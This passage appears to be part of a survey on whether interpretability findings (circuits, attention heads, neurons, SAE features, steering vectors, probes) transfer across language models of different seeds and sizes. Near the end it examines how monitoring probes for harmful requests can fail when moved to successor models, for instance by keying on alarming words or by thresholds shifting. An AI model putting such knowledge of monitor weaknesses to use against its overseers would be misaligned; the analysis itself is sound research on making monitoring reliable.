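In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues re-examined the transformers in the Clock and Pizza dispute. They grouped the first-layer neurons by frequency and studied the shape each group's combined activity forms across all pairs of inputs, rather than examining neurons one by one.

Their main theorem assumes that each neuron adds a wave in a to a wave in b, and that swapping the inputs makes no difference on average. If the two waves in each neuron peak at the same number, the activity forms a flat disc, in which the position of each input pair is the sum of two points on a circle. This is what the Pizza algorithm computes, since the sum is twice the average. If the two peaks are unrelated, the activity forms a torus, a doughnut-like surface that keeps the two points separate and needs four dimensions. Neither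 case can produce the circle that the Clock algorithm would.

To find out which case applies, they trained 703 networks of each of four architectures, 2,812 in total. (Two of the paper's appendices make clear that 703 is the number per architecture, though one sentence seems to give it as the total.) The architectures were the transformers with fixed and ordinary attention and two MLPs, one that adds the embeddings of a and b and one that places them side by side. For each neuron, the researchers recorded the pair of inputs that activated it most. In both transformers and in the MLP that adds the embeddings, these pairs were mostly close to a = b, which means the peaks match and the shape is a disc.

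They compared the architectures using the maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure of the distance between distributions that is 0 when they are identical. The two transformers were only 0.034 apart. The MLP that adds embeddings was 0.097 from the transformer with fixed attention and 0.124 from the one with ordinary attention. The MLP that places embeddings side by side was further from both, at 0.199 and 0.172. The researchers also analyzed the networks that Zhong and colleagues released as examples of each algorithm. In both, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in the first-layer neurons for one frequency, so the supposed Clock network also contained a disc.

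This is strong evidence that the transformers' first layers are much more alike than Zhong and colleagues thought. They aren't identical, since the distance of 0.034 is small but statistically significant. Zhong and colleagues' measure of how similarly the two inputs affect the scores also still separates the transformers fairly well, with a distance of 0.77. Some neurons in the transformers with ordinary attention also contain a wave in a + b, which is what the Clock algorithm computes. Ordinary attention may therefore compute part of the Clock algorithm, but not enough to determine the overall shape.

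The MLP that places embeddings side by side is a clearer exception, because it learns a torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still count it as support for universality, because a simple projection turns the torus into the disc and all four architectures then map their shape to something close to a circle of answers. But the projection discards information, such as the difference between 3 + 4 and 4 + 3, which are separate points on the torus but the same point on the disc. Networks with a disc also respond weakly when the two numbers are far apart on the circle, while those with a torus respond about equally to every pair. Someone who had studied only the transformers would therefore wrongly expect this MLP to respond weakly to some pairs.

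### How the verdict depends on the level of description

The studies of modular addition disagree more about how much detail two explanations must share to count as the same than about the networks themselves. The table lists, from most general to most specific, claims that someone might make after studying one transformer with fixed attention.

| Claim about the transformer | Does it hold for other networks that add perfectly? |
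|---|---|
| It narrows down the answer with several frequencies. | Yes, for nearly all the networks that McCracken and colleagues studied |
| It uses only a handful of frequencies. | Yes, except for MLPs with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings |
| Its first-layer neurons for one frequency form a disc. | Usually in three of the four architectures, but not in the MLP that places embeddings side by side |
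| Its main frequencies are 3, 17 and 44. | Only by chance, since they vary with the seed |

McCracken and colleagues use "algorithm" to mean the strategy of the whole network. They suggest that earlier researchers disagreed partly because they used the word for what a network does with one frequency. At the level of the whole network, the Clock and the Pizza are two ways to carry out the same step, much as two programs can run the same search while storing their data differently.

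General claims cover more networks but predict less about each one. Suppose we know only that a new network adds modulo 5 by combining angles on a circle, using a single frequency. We can predict that it will answer 2 for 3 + 4, but we could predict that just from knowing that it is accurate. We can't predict whether its next-highest-scoring answers will be 1 and 3 or 0 and 4, or which neurons to disable to make it fail.

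The general claim still makes the next network much easier to explain than the first. Since we already know that the neurons follow waves, we only have to measure each neuron's frequency, which we can do with a standard calculation, the Fourier transform. For S5, we would also have to check that the next network has the whole circuit, since 45 of Wu and colleagues' 100 networks did not match their description.

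## Attention heads and circuits across seeds, sizes and training

Language models are too large for the exhaustive checks possible with small algebra networks, so researchers compare individual parts, usually attention heads. Heads that match in one respect, such as what they attend to, may still differ in their layer, when they form during training, or what they contribute to the output.

### Matching heads between training runs

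Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 1,210 small language models to measure how much attention heads vary with the random seed. They trained 24 configurations 50 times each, covering every combination of depth (2, 4 or 8 layers), heads per layer (8 or 16), optimizer (one of two) and the presence or absence of MLP blocks. They trained two more configurations only five times each. Both have 12 layers with 12 heads each, like GPT-2 small, and they differ in the optimizer.

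A head's attention on a prompt forms a table. Each row belongs to one token and shows how that token divides its attention among itself and the tokens before it. The tokens are the same for every model, so researchers can compare these tables directly, without first aligning the models' residual streams. Bali and colleagues scored each head in four steps:

1. Take a head in one model, the anchor, and compute the cosine similarity between its table and the table of every head in the same layer of a second model. Identical tables score 1, and tables that never put attention in the same place score 0.
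2. Average the similarity of each pair of heads over 100 prompts.
3. Keep only the highest average, which belongs to the head's best match in the second model.
4. Repeat this with every other model of the same configuration and average the results.

For N models, the stability of a head h is therefore

S(h) = (1/(N − 1)) × Σₙ maxⱼ s(h, hₙⱼ),

where s is the average similarity over the prompts and hₙⱼ is head j in the same layer of model n.

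In one 8-layer configuration with MLP blocks and 8 heads per layer, average stability was 1.0 in layer 1 but about 0.70 in layer 5. The first and last layers were generally more stable than the middle ones. The gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper models. In models with 8 or 12 layers, the least stable layer was 40% to 80% of the way through the network.

Bali and colleagues also searched every layer of the other model for each head's match. This raised the scores only slightly. The best match for most heads was still in the same layer, but for heads in the middle layers it was often in a neighboring one.

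### What the matching score can miss

The score depends partly on prompt length, even when the heads behave the same way. Suppose one head always attends to the previous token and another always attends to the first token of the prompt. The first token can attend only to itself, and the token before the second is the first, so the two heads' tables match in their first two rows and nowhere else. Their cosine similarity is therefore 2/n for a prompt of n tokens, which is 0.4 for 5 tokens, 0.2 for 10 and 0.04 for 50. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as they lengthened prompts from 5 to 50 tokens. They attributed this to more varied interactions between tokens, but at least part of the fall probably comes from the way the score is calculated.

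The score also allows several heads in one model to match the same head in another. Suppose a layer has two heads, and in model A both attend to the previous token. In model B, one attends to the previous token and the other to the first token. On 10-token prompts, both of model A's heads perfectly match the previous-token head in model B, so the layer's stability is 1 when A is the anchor. When B is the anchor, the best match for its second head scores only 0.2, so the layer's stability is 0.6. One-to-one matching would give 0.6 in both directions.

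The drop from 1.0 to 0.70 in the middle layers may partly reflect greater variety among the heads there. Bali and colleagues compared each head with the others in its own layer and found that heads in early and late layers resemble one another more than heads in the middle do. If all eight heads in layer 1 have similar attention, each will closely match some head in another model almost regardless of which heads correspond. A fairer test would compare a head's best match in another model with its best match within its own layer. A head that scores 0.70 against another model and 0.30 within its own layer has recurred to a considerable extent.

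Even a perfect score would show only that two heads read from the same places, not that they copy the same information.

### Weight decay, ablation and the residual stream

The optimizer had a large effect on how stable heads were across seeds in the deeper models. Half of the configurations used Adam without weight decay, and the other half used AdamW with a weight decay of 0.1, which shrinks the weights slightly at each training step. AdamW clearly made heads more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models with MLP blocks and in all the models without them. It made little difference in the 2- and 4-layer models with MLP blocks. The models predicted text about equally well with either optimizer, so training recipes that give similar performance can differ in how well explanations transfer between seeds.

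The comparison is clearest for the 8-layer models because both versions had the same learning rate. In the 12-layer models, the AdamW version also had twice the learning rate of the Adam version, so weight decay may not explain the whole difference.

Bali and colleagues suggest that weight decay helps by keeping weights from growing too large. Layers with larger query weights (the weights that compute a head's query vectors) tended to have less stable heads. The correlation between query weight size and head stability was negative in every configuration with at least four layers, but ranged from −0.96 to −0.03. The correlations reported for the two-layer models are exactly −1 or 1 because any two points lie on a straight line, so they don't show how strong the relationship is.

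To find out whether unstable heads matter, the researchers set the output of one head at a time to zero and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Within each layer, they correlated this damage with the heads' stability. The correlations were small and noisy but tended to be more negative in deeper layers. Bali and colleagues concluded that unstable heads become more important with depth, and that the components most important to a model's predictions may be the hardest to find again in another copy.

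This conclusion goes further than the evidence. In a layer with eight heads, a correlation must exceed about 0.71 in size to be significant at the 5% level, and these correlations were small. The test also set outputs to zero, a crude form of ablation that Wang and colleagues found noisy in GPT-2 small. The trend is a good reason to repeat the test with many anchor models and a gentler ablation.

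The study also reports that the residual stream is more stable than the attention heads, but the researchers measured the two differently. They compared attention tables using cosine similarity and residual streams using a nonlinear version of CKA, which compares how two sets of activations group the same inputs. These measures are on different scales, so a higher CKA score does not mean closer agreement. The residual stream also contains each token's original vector and the output of every earlier layer, while an attention table describes a single head. It's plausible that models divide the same work differently among their heads and end up with similar streams, as Li and colleagues found for groups of neurons in image classifiers. To test this, researchers could apply the same measure to the stream and to the combined output of each layer's heads.

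### Consistent timing, less consistent position

Corresponding heads in different models may also form at similar points in training. Trott compared Pythia models at four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine seeds at each size, to look for heads that attend to the previous token. For each head, Trott measured the average share of attention that tokens gave to the token just before them, using sentences from ten English stories. Trott then tracked the highest-scoring head in each of the 36 models across 16 checkpoints.

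The highest score generally rose sharply at around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens of training. A single curve fitted to all 36 models explained 95% of the variation in these scores. In larger models the rise began slightly earlier, was steeper and reached a higher peak. The heads' positions varied more. In the smallest model they varied between layers 3 and 4, and across sizes they tended only loosely toward the middle layers.

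Trott also correlated the models' curves with one another and found an average correlation of 0.99 between models of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because almost any two rising curves correlate strongly. For example, the numbers from 0 to 15 and their squares have a correlation of 0.96, although the first series rises steadily and the second accelerates. Correlation also doesn't measure differences in height. If the best head in one model always scored half as much as the best head in another, the two curves would have a correlation of 1.

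The choice of checkpoints also affects the correlation. Twelve of the 16 come from the first 1,000 steps, when most scores are still low, so the correlation depends heavily on whether both curves are low before step 1,000 and high after it.

The time of onset is better evidence. In the fitted curve, the rise occurs between steps 512 and 2,000 of 143,000. But all these models share a batch size, training schedule and training data. Their learning rate, for instance, increases until about step 2,000 and then declines. The shared timing might therefore result from the shared training setup, and testing other Pythia models cannot determine whether it does.

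Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied more specialized heads, which help the model settle the meaning of an ambiguous word. For example, "lamb" means food in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". They measured the distance between a model's activations for the word in such pairs of sentences, and how well these distances predicted people's ratings of how related the two meanings were. The distances explained 15% of the variation in the ratings for Pythia-14M and 52% for Pythia-410M.

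In the standard copy of Pythia-14M, two heads in layer 3 attended strongly from the noun to the word that determines its meaning. Rivière and Trott disabled the attention of these heads, separately and together, and did the same to two other heads in the layer for comparison. On average over training, disabling the first pair removed about 21 percentage points more of the model's original score than disabling the comparison pair. This is evidence that the first two heads contribute to the behavior and don't merely attend to the right word.

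Rivière and Trott then repeated the attention measurements, though not the ablations, on the nine other seeds of Pythia-14M. In every seed, attention to the deciding word rose most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head that attended to it most was in layer 3 in about half of the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest. They compare this to the lobster circuits that Prinz and colleagues simulated, in which different parameters produced nearly the same rhythm.

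The agreement with Trott's results on timing and layers is not independent confirmation, because the two studies probably found many of the same heads. In the seed comparison's sentences, the deciding word always comes directly before the noun, so any head that attends to the previous token will seem to respond to that word in particular. When Rivière and Trott changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb" and tested the standard copy, one of its two heads attended to "of" instead of "friendly".

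It is also unclear which part of the seed determines whether the head forms in layer 3 or layer 4. Rivière and Trott say that all the seeds share the same sequence of training tokens, but van der Wal and colleagues, who trained the models, varied both the starting weights and the composition of the batches.

Relative depth may be more useful than layer number for comparing heads in models of different sizes. Bali and colleagues mapped the heads from all their architectures, placing heads close together if they responded similarly to the prompts. Heads at similar relative depths formed clusters, even when their networks had different numbers of layers. This supports claims such as "in the middle third of the network", but a developer couldn't use it to identify which head to disable.

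### How alike the seeds behave

Pythia models of the same size trained from different seeds often give different answers, which makes internal differences between them less surprising. Van der Wal and colleagues compared each seed's multiple-choice answers with those of the original model of the same size. On two science tests, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, rose to about 0.7 near training step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If chance agreement is 25%, as with four equally likely options, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models choose the same answer on about 62% of questions.

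Accuracy was much more consistent than this, so the models score similarly but give different answers. The difference between previous-token heads in layers 3 and 4 may contribute to the differing answers, or the heads could be doing the same thing in two ways. Nobody has yet tested which is true.

Training can also go wrong with particular seeds. Among the 50 runs in the collection, van der Wal and colleagues found two outliers, both with 410 million parameters. Their loss rose suddenly during training, and their final accuracy was unusually far from that of the other seeds. The researchers summarized each checkpoint by statistics of its weights, such as their overall size and variance, and used a statistical model to sort the checkpoints into five states. The normal runs passed through the states in order, but the two outliers left the third state early and skipped the fourth, long before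 their accuracy fell.

An explanation based on one of these two runs might not hold for the other eight of the same size. Someone with only one run would have no other seeds to compare it with.

### A stable algorithm with changing heads

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) examined how circuits vary with model size and further training. They searched for circuits in six Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints spanning 300 billion tokens of training. They also measured the performance of models with up to 12 billion parameters. They did not compare seeds, since they used only one training run for each size.

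For each of the study's four tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the full model's performance. The last column shows how closely the number of components in the circuit, averaged over training, followed model size.

| Task | Example | Correlation between circuit size and model size |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | Choosing "Mary" over "John" | 0.72 |
| Gendered pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't", followed by "he" | 0.6 |
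| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", followed by a number above 32 | 0.9 |
| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet", followed by "are" | 0.72 |

With six models, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant, so only the greater-than result is significant on its own. Still, all four correlations have the same sign, so a claim such as "26 heads do it" is unlikely to carry over to a larger model.

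The models learned each task after similar amounts of training, and the relevant heads appeared at about the same time. Name movers, the heads that copy the correct name in the Mary-and-John task, formed after 2 to 8 billion tokens, just before or as performance improved. On this task, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned about as fast as the 160-million-parameter model.

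The heads that perform a function can change later in training. In Pythia-160M, one head in layer 4 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Toward the end of training, the main successor head, which raises the probability of the next item in a series such as numbers or weekdays, lost that function while a head in layer 11 gained it. The model's performance on the tasks stayed fairly stable throughout. An explanation based on these heads at one checkpoint would therefore be wrong at a later one.

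To find out whether the algorithm had changed as well, Tigges and colleagues worked out how Pythia-160M solves the Mary-and-John task at the end of training. Their account has three steps:

1. Some heads detect that a name has occurred before. In Pythia-160M these are induction heads, while larger models also use duplicate-token heads, which attend to earlier copies of the current token.
2. S-inhibition heads pass this information on, which steers the name movers away from the repeated name.
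3. Name movers copy the other name to the end of the sentence. Copy-suppression heads, which lower the probability of words that have already occurred, reduce the chance of the repeated one.

For each step, the researchers measured how much of the effect came from the expected heads. They ablated those heads' input to the next step, then divided the resulting damage by the damage from ablating all of that step's inputs. For example, if ablating all the inputs to the name movers lowered the model's preference for "Mary" by 2 points, and ablating only the S-inhibition heads' input lowered it by 1.2, the share would be 60%.

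They calculated these shares for models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many checkpoints after the circuit had formed. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. They did not change sharply when individual heads gained or lost a function. This is good evidence that the three steps persist through further training and across model sizes.

However, this evidence supports only an outline of a shared mechanism. If the identified components account for 50% of the effect, the other half comes from components that might work differently in each model. The researchers also tested only for steps they already had in mind, so if a model reached the answer another way, the tests would show only a lower share for the expected steps.

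Some details of the circuit differ between models. In GPT-2 small, copy-suppression heads make the model less likely to give the correct name, but Tigges and colleagues found that they help in the Pythia models, where they mainly suppress the wrong name. A researcher who applied the GPT-2 account to Pythia would describe the steps correctly but would wrongly expect removing these heads to improve performance.

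The study also compared whole circuits from different checkpoints. Circuits in larger models generally changed less, although the gendered-pronoun circuit could change considerably even late in training. Some of this change may come from the search method, since repeating a search on the same fixed model can also return a different circuit. The evidence that individual heads swap roles is stronger because it comes from tests of what each head does.

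In later work, Biderman and colleagues cite Tigges and colleagues and Rivière and Trott to argue that researchers should describe mechanisms at a level that stays the same across models. They add that even high-level mechanisms vary widely between models in a range of settings, and that the models then behave differently in unusual cases. A more general description therefore may not transfer, so researchers still have to check it on other models.

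Word-sense heads can work differently in models of different sizes. In Pythia-14M, Rivière and Trott found almost entirely separate sets of heads for deciding words that were verbs and deciding words that were nouns. In Pythia-410M, several heads attended to the deciding word whether it was an adjective, a noun or a verb, and some still did so when other words came in between. The smaller model's heads would be a poor guide to these because they are more specialized.

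Single heads also mattered less in the larger model. Disabling the best candidates had an effect about 30 times smaller in Pythia-410M than in Pythia-14M, and the researchers detected no effect in the layer that best separated the meanings. Rivière and Trott suggest that the larger model's 384 heads overlap in what they do. If so, a claim that a behavior depends on one or two heads may hold in a small model but not in a large one, even when both contain heads of the same kind.

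Tigges and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to harder tasks. They chose tasks that small models can learn, and harder tasks might allow a greater variety of algorithms. All their models also belong to one family and were trained on the same data.

### Induction heads as the strongest case

Researchers have found induction heads in more models than any other mechanism discussed here. These heads continue patterns from earlier in the text. For example, if "Mrs Dursley" has appeared in a story, they make "Dursley" more likely after a later "Mrs".

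*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by two tests, both run on a sequence of random tokens followed by the same sequence again. An induction head must attend to the token that came after the earlier copy of the current one, and its output must make that token more likely. Because the sequence is random, a head can't pass by relying on common phrases the model learned in training.

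"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" analyzed 34 transformers of different sizes and designs. In the standard models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Some small models trained on a different dataset went through the same change.

The models also got better at using earlier text over the same period. Olsson and colleagues measured this as the drop in loss from the 50th to the 500th token of a passage. The drop grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, the unit of loss. A drop of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position (e^0.4 ≈ 1.5).

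One-layer models never went through this change, probably because an induction head needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer.

Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the architecture. They replaced each head's key vector kⱼ at position j with

a × kⱼ + (1 − a) × kⱼ₋₁,

where training sets a value of a between 0 and 1 for each head. Every position's key can then carry information about the previous token without help from an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models did learn to use earlier text, and deeper models learned to do so sooner.

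This experiment also suggests why the mechanism recurs. Repeated text is common, predicting it lowers the loss, and a standard transformer has few simple ways to do it. Trott similarly points out that what induction heads do is close to next-token prediction itself. When a task has many possible solutions, models are less likely to learn the same one, so the recurrence of induction heads is weak evidence that other circuits will recur.

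The evidence for what induction heads contribute is stronger in small models than in large ones. In small attention-only models, ablations showed that these heads produced almost all of the improvement in prediction that came from earlier text. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their largest models. There they relied mainly on the fact that induction heads formed at the same time as the models got better at using earlier text. They had only about 15 checkpoints for some of these models, and they note that something else, such as learning to combine layers, could have caused both changes.

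Later studies have confirmed that induction heads recur but have qualified their timing. Tigges and colleagues found that the heads form soon after 2 billion tokens in most Pythia models. However, *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that this number depends on the batch size and the length of the training sequences, and gives a formula that predicts it well. The study also compared models trained with three seeds for each of six combinations of batch size and sequence length, and found little variation between seeds.

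The figure of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens therefore results partly from how researchers usually train these models. Researchers could not have learned this from the Pythia models, which all use the same batch size and sequence length. Someone who trained a model with much smaller batches and expected induction heads at 2 billion tokens could look at the wrong checkpoints. They could use the formula to work out which checkpoints to examine.

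How much a model relies on its induction heads can also change during training. Biderman and colleagues cite studies in which models could learn from earlier text in their context only during an early stage of training, and in which models relied less on induction heads for a task as they memorized it in their weights. A developer who finds induction heads in a new model would therefore still have to ablate them to learn how much a particular behavior depends on them.

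## Features, probes and steering vectors across models

Developers often want to reuse something smaller than a circuit, such as a useful direction in one model's activations. They may want to find the same feature in the next model, or build a tool around it, such as a probe or a steering vector. A probe is a simple classifier that reads activations and predicts something about the input or the model's upcoming answer. A steering vector is a direction that developers add to the activations to change the model's behavior. Either tool might transfer to another model even if the surrounding circuit does not.

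### Neurons that recur across seeds

Single neurons are the easiest parts to compare because each has one activation per token and researchers don't have to align anything first. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 medium models trained from different random seeds. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each of the other four whose activations correlated best with its own over 100 million tokens.

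With 98,304 neurons to choose from, some will correlate fairly well by chance. The researchers therefore repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer, and subtracted the result. The excess correlation of neuron i is

ϱᵢ = average over the other models of (maxⱼ corr(i, j) − maxₖ corr(i, k)),

where j runs over a model's neurons and k over the random mixtures. They called a neuron universal if ϱᵢ was above 0.5, a threshold they admit is arbitrary.

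1,253 neurons, or 1.3%, passed. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M but 4.2% in GPT-2 small, which surprised the researchers. Neurons with a close match in one of the other four models usually had one in all four.

Some universal neurons respond to a particular letter, to a comma in the previous token, to medical text or to a position in the passage. Others are easier to describe by their effects. They raise or lower the probability of a set of tokens (such as years between 1700 and 2050), change how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, or effectively switch off an attention head by making it attend to the first token.

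Gurnee and colleagues expected universal neurons to be easier to interpret than others, and the evidence supports this. These neurons are inactive on most tokens and occasionally very active, as expected if each responded to a single feature. Most of those the researchers inspected had a clear meaning. But a neuron with a clear meaning in one model may have no counterpart in another. The models may still have much in common even though the other 98.7% of neurons are not universal, since models may spread the same information over different groups of neurons, as Li and colleagues found in image classifiers.

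### Matching SAE features between models

Even two SAEs trained on the same model differ in many of their features, so researchers can't expect a complete match between models. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) tested the weaker hypothesis that features are arranged similarly in different models.

One study paired each feature in one model's sparse autoencoder (SAE) with the feature in another model's SAE whose activations correlated best with it. It then compared the two sets of decoder vectors, which the SAEs use to reconstruct the models' activations from features. The comparison used SVCCA, a form of canonical correlation that first discards directions with little variance. For middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, the score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when features were paired at random.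 A stricter measure of whether features far apart in one model are also far apart in the other gave only 0.195.

These scores cover only 10% to 30% of the feature pairs. Lan and colleagues dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs whose top five tokens had no keyword in common, and cases where several features matched the same one. Dropping the punctuation pairs raised the scores considerably, so the 0.70 applies to a subset that the researchers selected partly for matching well. Results also varied by topic. In a comparison of two Pythia models, features for emotions scored 0.83, against 0.15 for random pairing. In one pair of Gemma models, features for countries did not match significantly better than chance.

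Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, avoided the matching problem by training one SAE on four models at once. The models come from different families and have about a billion parameters each. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four share one list of features. The shared SAE explained 80.3% of the variance in the models' activations on average, compared with 83.1% for separate SAEs. It also let the researchers add new models later and reuse the existing feature descriptions.

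Learning a shared list of features for several models saves a lot of labeling, but it is weaker evidence that the models had the same features to begin with. Training rewards agreement, because the features chosen for one model must also help reconstruct the activations of the others. Ognev and colleagues therefore claim only that such a list can be learned for these models.

### One rotation between Pythia seeds

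McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested whether an SAE trained on one model works on another trained from a different seed. SAEs were scored by explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction, 0 for always guessing the average activation, and negative for anything worse. When McCann applied an SAE from one Pythia-70M seed to the activations of eight others, the average score ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 across layers and was negative in most of the network. After McCann rotated the other models' activations using Procrustes alignment, the same SAE scored between 0.85 and 0.99.

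McCann concludes that the seeds learn the same features in randomly rotated coordinates. The initial failure fits this account, since nothing in the residual stream gives individual coordinates a fixed meaning. The recovery is weaker evidence than it looks, because a rotation that lined up the main directions of variation might restore the score even if the features differed. McCann also trained a small transformer to match brackets, and found that random noise with the same mean and covariance as its activations scored 0.94 to 0.98. An SAE can therefore score well on data that contains no features, as long as the data varies along the right directions.

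A better test is whether the same SAE features are active on the same tokens in both models. Rotation raised the average correlation on this test from 0.01–0.08 to 0.25–0.44, which still leaves most of the variation in a typical feature's activity unexplained.

Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with random rotation. McCann trained a separate SAE on each seed and compared their decoder vectors without aligning them first. The average cosine similarity between a feature and its best match was 0.91 to 0.93. If the coordinates were randomly rotated, the decoder vectors should be rotated too, and the best match among about 4,000 unrelated directions in a 512-dimensional stream would have a similarity of only about 0.16. McCann argues that the decoders align while the encoders do not, but both work in the same residual stream, so a rotation should affect both.

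This pattern would appear if every SAE began with the same random decoder vectors and training moved most of them only slightly. The vectors would then match across SAEs regardless of what the language models had learned. The paper does not state how McCann initialized the SAEs. Anyone with the trained SAEs could check whether features with the same number usually match, which would happen by chance only about once in 4,000 times. Retraining the SAEs from different starting weights would show whether the pattern depends on shared ones.

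Until someone does this, the decoder similarity is not evidence of shared features. The recovery after rotation doesn't depend on that similarity, because the rotation experiment applies a single SAE to every model. The recovery supports the narrower conclusion that one rotation aligns much of the variation in these models' activations.

The evidence that the rotations are random is also limited. McCann compared their eigenvalues and their distance from the identity matrix with those of random rotations. A transformation that moves every coordinate along by one place is very regular, but it would pass both tests. McCann's third test ruled out simple reorderings like this one, but the same transformation described in different coordinates would pass all three tests.

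According to the paper's abstract, rotation also transfers steering vectors. However, the experiments applied the vectors to other seeds without rotating them, and McCann's own summary, *Features of SAEs are universal*, lists success with rotated vectors as a prediction.

### Learning a map between two models

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, tested steering vectors after aligning the activations of pairs of different-sized models from the same family. They learned an affine map, which multiplies the smaller model's activation h by a matrix P and adds a vector b, choosing P and b to bring hP + b as close as possible to the larger model's activation on the same text. Unlike a rotation, this map can stretch directions and connect activations with different numbers of dimensions.

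To test the map, they ran the first layers of the smaller model, mapped the result, and finished the computation in the larger model. Combining GPT-2 small with GPT-2 medium gave a loss of 3.08, about the same as GPT-2 small alone (3.07) but worse than GPT-2 medium alone (2.77). Combining Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-2-9B gave a loss of 3.28, worse than either model alone (2.52 and 2.36).

Chen and colleagues then used steering vectors to make the Gemma models respond in other languages. Each vector was the difference between a model's average activations on text in the target language and on English text. The table shows how often Gemma-2-9B responded in the target language to 163 prompts that did not ask for it.

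| Language | With the 9B model's own vector | With a vector mapped from the 2B model |
|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |
| Bulgarian | 24% | 0% |
| French | 9% | 69% |

The 2B model's Greek vector failed to transfer, although it worked 85% of the time in the 2B model itself. So both models have a direction that produces Greek, but the map does not convert one into the other. The map's training data may have contained too little Greek, since the researchers trained it on web text and transfer worked better for languages that are more common there. In French, the transferred vector worked much better than the 9B model's own, so a model's native vector is not always the best one for it.

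Whole SAEs transferred less well. An SAE moved from the 2B to the 9B model left 42% of the variance unexplained, compared with 21% in the model it came from. This is partly because the smaller model's stream has fewer dimensions, so its features cannot cover all of the larger model's. Still, starting from a transferred SAE reduced the computing needed to train one on Pythia-160M by 30% to 50%.

Features for sentence structure, such as one for the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently in the GPT-2 pair, while features for meaning tended to transfer either well or hardly at all. Chen and colleagues also transferred a feature that switches off an attention head in GPT-2 small. It kept this role in GPT-2 medium, where it switched off a head, but it also made another head more active.

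Other studies have used different methods to transfer steering vectors between models. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fits a map between two models' unembeddings, the vectors that turn the final residual stream into a score for each token. In most cases, mapped vectors from Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters had similar effects in the 8-billion-parameter model. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) also reports successfully steering a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with vectors from a smaller one.

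### Reusing a probe without a learned map

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each input by how it relates to other inputs. They run the same few hundred example texts, called anchors, through every model. For a new text x and an anchor aᵢ, they compute the angle

rᵢ(x) = arccos( g(x)·g(aᵢ) / (‖g(x)‖ × ‖g(aᵢ)‖) ),

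where g(x) joins the activations from all layers into one long vector. With 300 anchors, every model gives 300 numbers, whatever its size. Rotating a model's activations does not change the angles, so a probe that reads these numbers needs no alignment.

One study trained probes on one model and applied them unchanged to others, using six models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. It measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, where 50% is chance. Transferred probes kept at least 85% of their above-chance performance on average. On questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, probes that predicted the correct answer scored 96.2% on their own model and 95.9% on others. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the score fell from 89.1% to 72.5%, so the transferred probes kept 58% of their above-chance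 performance.

A probe trained on the target model itself does well on TruthfulQA, so the model contains the information, but the transferred probe can't extract it reliably. Bakker and Louizos acknowledge that transfer can fail in this way. The method's main advantage is that it needs no labeled examples from the new model, but without any, a developer couldn't tell whether a particular probe had transferred as well as the MMLU probes or as poorly as the TruthfulQA ones.

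Probes transfer much better when one model descends from the other. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests in four base models, then applied them, without realigning them, to two successors of each: a chat model and a reasoning model made by training the base model on another model's written reasoning. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35° in the successors, but the probes' AUROC (where 1 is perfect) changed by −0.011 to +0.027.

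The rotation did so little damage because the separation a probe measures between the two classes shrinks slowly at first as the angle grows. If a direction rotates by an angle θ away from the one the probe reads, the separation is multiplied by cos θ. At 35°, 82% of it remains, which is still enough to rank most prompts correctly. Two random directions in a stream with thousands of dimensions are close to 90° apart, so almost none of it would remain. This is consistent with raw activations being usable between related models but not, in McCann's experiments, between models trained from different seeds.

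However, the probes may have detected alarming words rather than harm. On a second set of prompts, they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, and their advantage over a classifier given only the text fell to as little as 0.03. A probe that responds to alarming words could transfer well because both models receive the same words.

AUROC also does not depend on the threshold at which a monitor raises an alarm. If every score in the new model were lower by the same amount, the AUROC would not change, but a monitor with the old threshold would miss more harmful requests.

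### The Platonic representation hypothesis

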